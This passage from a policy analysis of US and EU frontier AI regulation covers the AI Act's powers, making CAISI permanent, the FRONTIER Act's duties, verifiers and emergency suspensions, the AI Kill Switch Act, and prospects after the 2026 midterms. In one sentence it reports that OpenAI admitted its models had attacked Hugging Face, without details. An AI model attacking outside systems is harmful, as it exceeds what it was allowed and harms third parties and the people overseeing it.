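The Commission gave signatories some leeway in the first year if they were implementing the code in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell whether signatories behave better than companies that did not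 sign.

The AI Act is formal regulation, but it does not require a licence for frontier models. A developer must tell the Commission when a model has reached the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes happens at 10²⁵ training operations. The developer can then release the model without waiting for an answer.

### A permanent CAISI

Congress could strengthen the American arrangement by writing CAISI into law, without imposing anything on companies. Senator Todd Young's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would do this. The commerce secretary would appoint its director, who would oversee evaluations of American and foreign systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

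A statute would stop an administration from abolishing the agency or reassigning all of its work. It would do less to protect the agency's independence, because the commerce secretary could still choose a compliant director. It also couldn't make a secretary fill the post promptly. Congress could add a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish a summary of each evaluation. Either would make political interference harder, and companies would still be free to withhold their models from the agency.

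Making CAISI a regulator would be riskier. Companies give it models without safeguards partly because it can't punish them. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have made CAISI a regulator. Under the draft, CAISI's director would license auditors and receive incident reports, and auditors could refer violations to the attorney general.

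The two authors later split the draft into separate bills. The one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, would instead give these powers to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. CAISI could then remain a tester that companies can speak to fairly freely, much as pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the agency that can suspend them. This works only if CAISI does not pass everything it learns to the under secretary, who would work in the same department.

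### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill's duties depend on a developer's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
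| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Let a licensed verifier assess on a continuing basis whether the safeguards are adequate |

Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, so the bill is formal regulation. But it would license only verifiers. A developer would not need anyone's approval to launch and could publish its report the same day.

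The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A verifier would probably struggle to weigh faster software development against a small chance of an epidemic. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic one.

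PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* reports that the bill would give verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except when their wilful misconduct leads to death or serious injury. The old objection to safe harbours applies here in a new form, because the immunity would protect the untested auditors themselves. Without some protection, though, few organisations would agree to assess a product that could cause a billion dollars of damage. A cap on damages would be a compromise, because verifiers would still lose money for careless work but one mistake would not bankrupt them.

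The bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company was using it only internally. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and what would end it. The secretary would also have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, after which the company could go to court.

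Anthropic had none of these protections against the June export controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedure. However, the Commerce Department based the June controls partly on the risk of foreign military-intelligence use, and officials might be able to avoid the new procedure by giving that reason again. The Center for American Progress wants a broader rule that would subject any restriction on a model to disclosure and judicial review, whatever power officials had used.

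### How close do the bills come to a licence?

Trahan is rewriting the bill. The new version would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest developers and require companies to report near misses. It would also let the government order corrections or a pause when a developer "fails to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems.

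| Bill | What would allow an order | What officials could order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or limits on development, release or internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's update | Failure to reduce catastrophic risk adequately | Specific corrections or a pause |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm | Slowing or shutting down the system |

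Trahan's update comes closest to licensing. The July text would let officials step in only when danger was imminent, while the update would let them do so because they thought a company's precautions were inadequate, which is roughly the judgment a licensing agency makes. The government would still have to act first, and a company that heard nothing could go ahead. But if developers started asking the department before every launch whether their safeguards were adequate, this could become de facto licensing backed by statute. The default release that De Mooy proposed for the current review would reduce that risk.

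The Kill Switch Act depends on how officials interpret "catastrophic harm". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes orders against systems that "can cause" it, while *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) describes orders after a deployed model "causes" it. The first reading would give officials much more power over releases. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A shutdown would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, as happened when Anthropic's models went offline in June. The power to slow a system down or switch off one function may therefore be more useful than the power to stop it completely.

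Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably accept a full licensing system if Congress authorised one, but warn that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem, since its most important rules would take 180 days to write and OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less time.

### What could pass after the midterms?

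None of these bills is law, and they will expire in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes them. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and that the parts of the original package could be recombined for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, the House Science Committee had passed bills containing most of the rest of the package, but none had reached the floor.

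Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so a binding law probably needs either President Trump's consent or a place in a bill he would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

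Democrats are also divided. House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before AI models are released, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company that now objects to the FRONTIER Act may come to see it as moderate by comparison.

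How far federal law should override state law may be the hardest part to settle. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This would please states such as California but remove much of what companies were getting in return for accepting audits and fines. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If she does, her stricter bill would be less likely to win the Republican votes it needs.

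A narrower law has a better chance of passing. Members of both parties could agree to make CAISI permanent or to require incident reports, neither of which would stop a launch. Some companies want more, including OpenAI, which has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Republicans may find it easier to vote for rules that a leading developer has requested. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and if those states pass their own frontier AI laws, more developers will have reason to ask Congress for a single national one.
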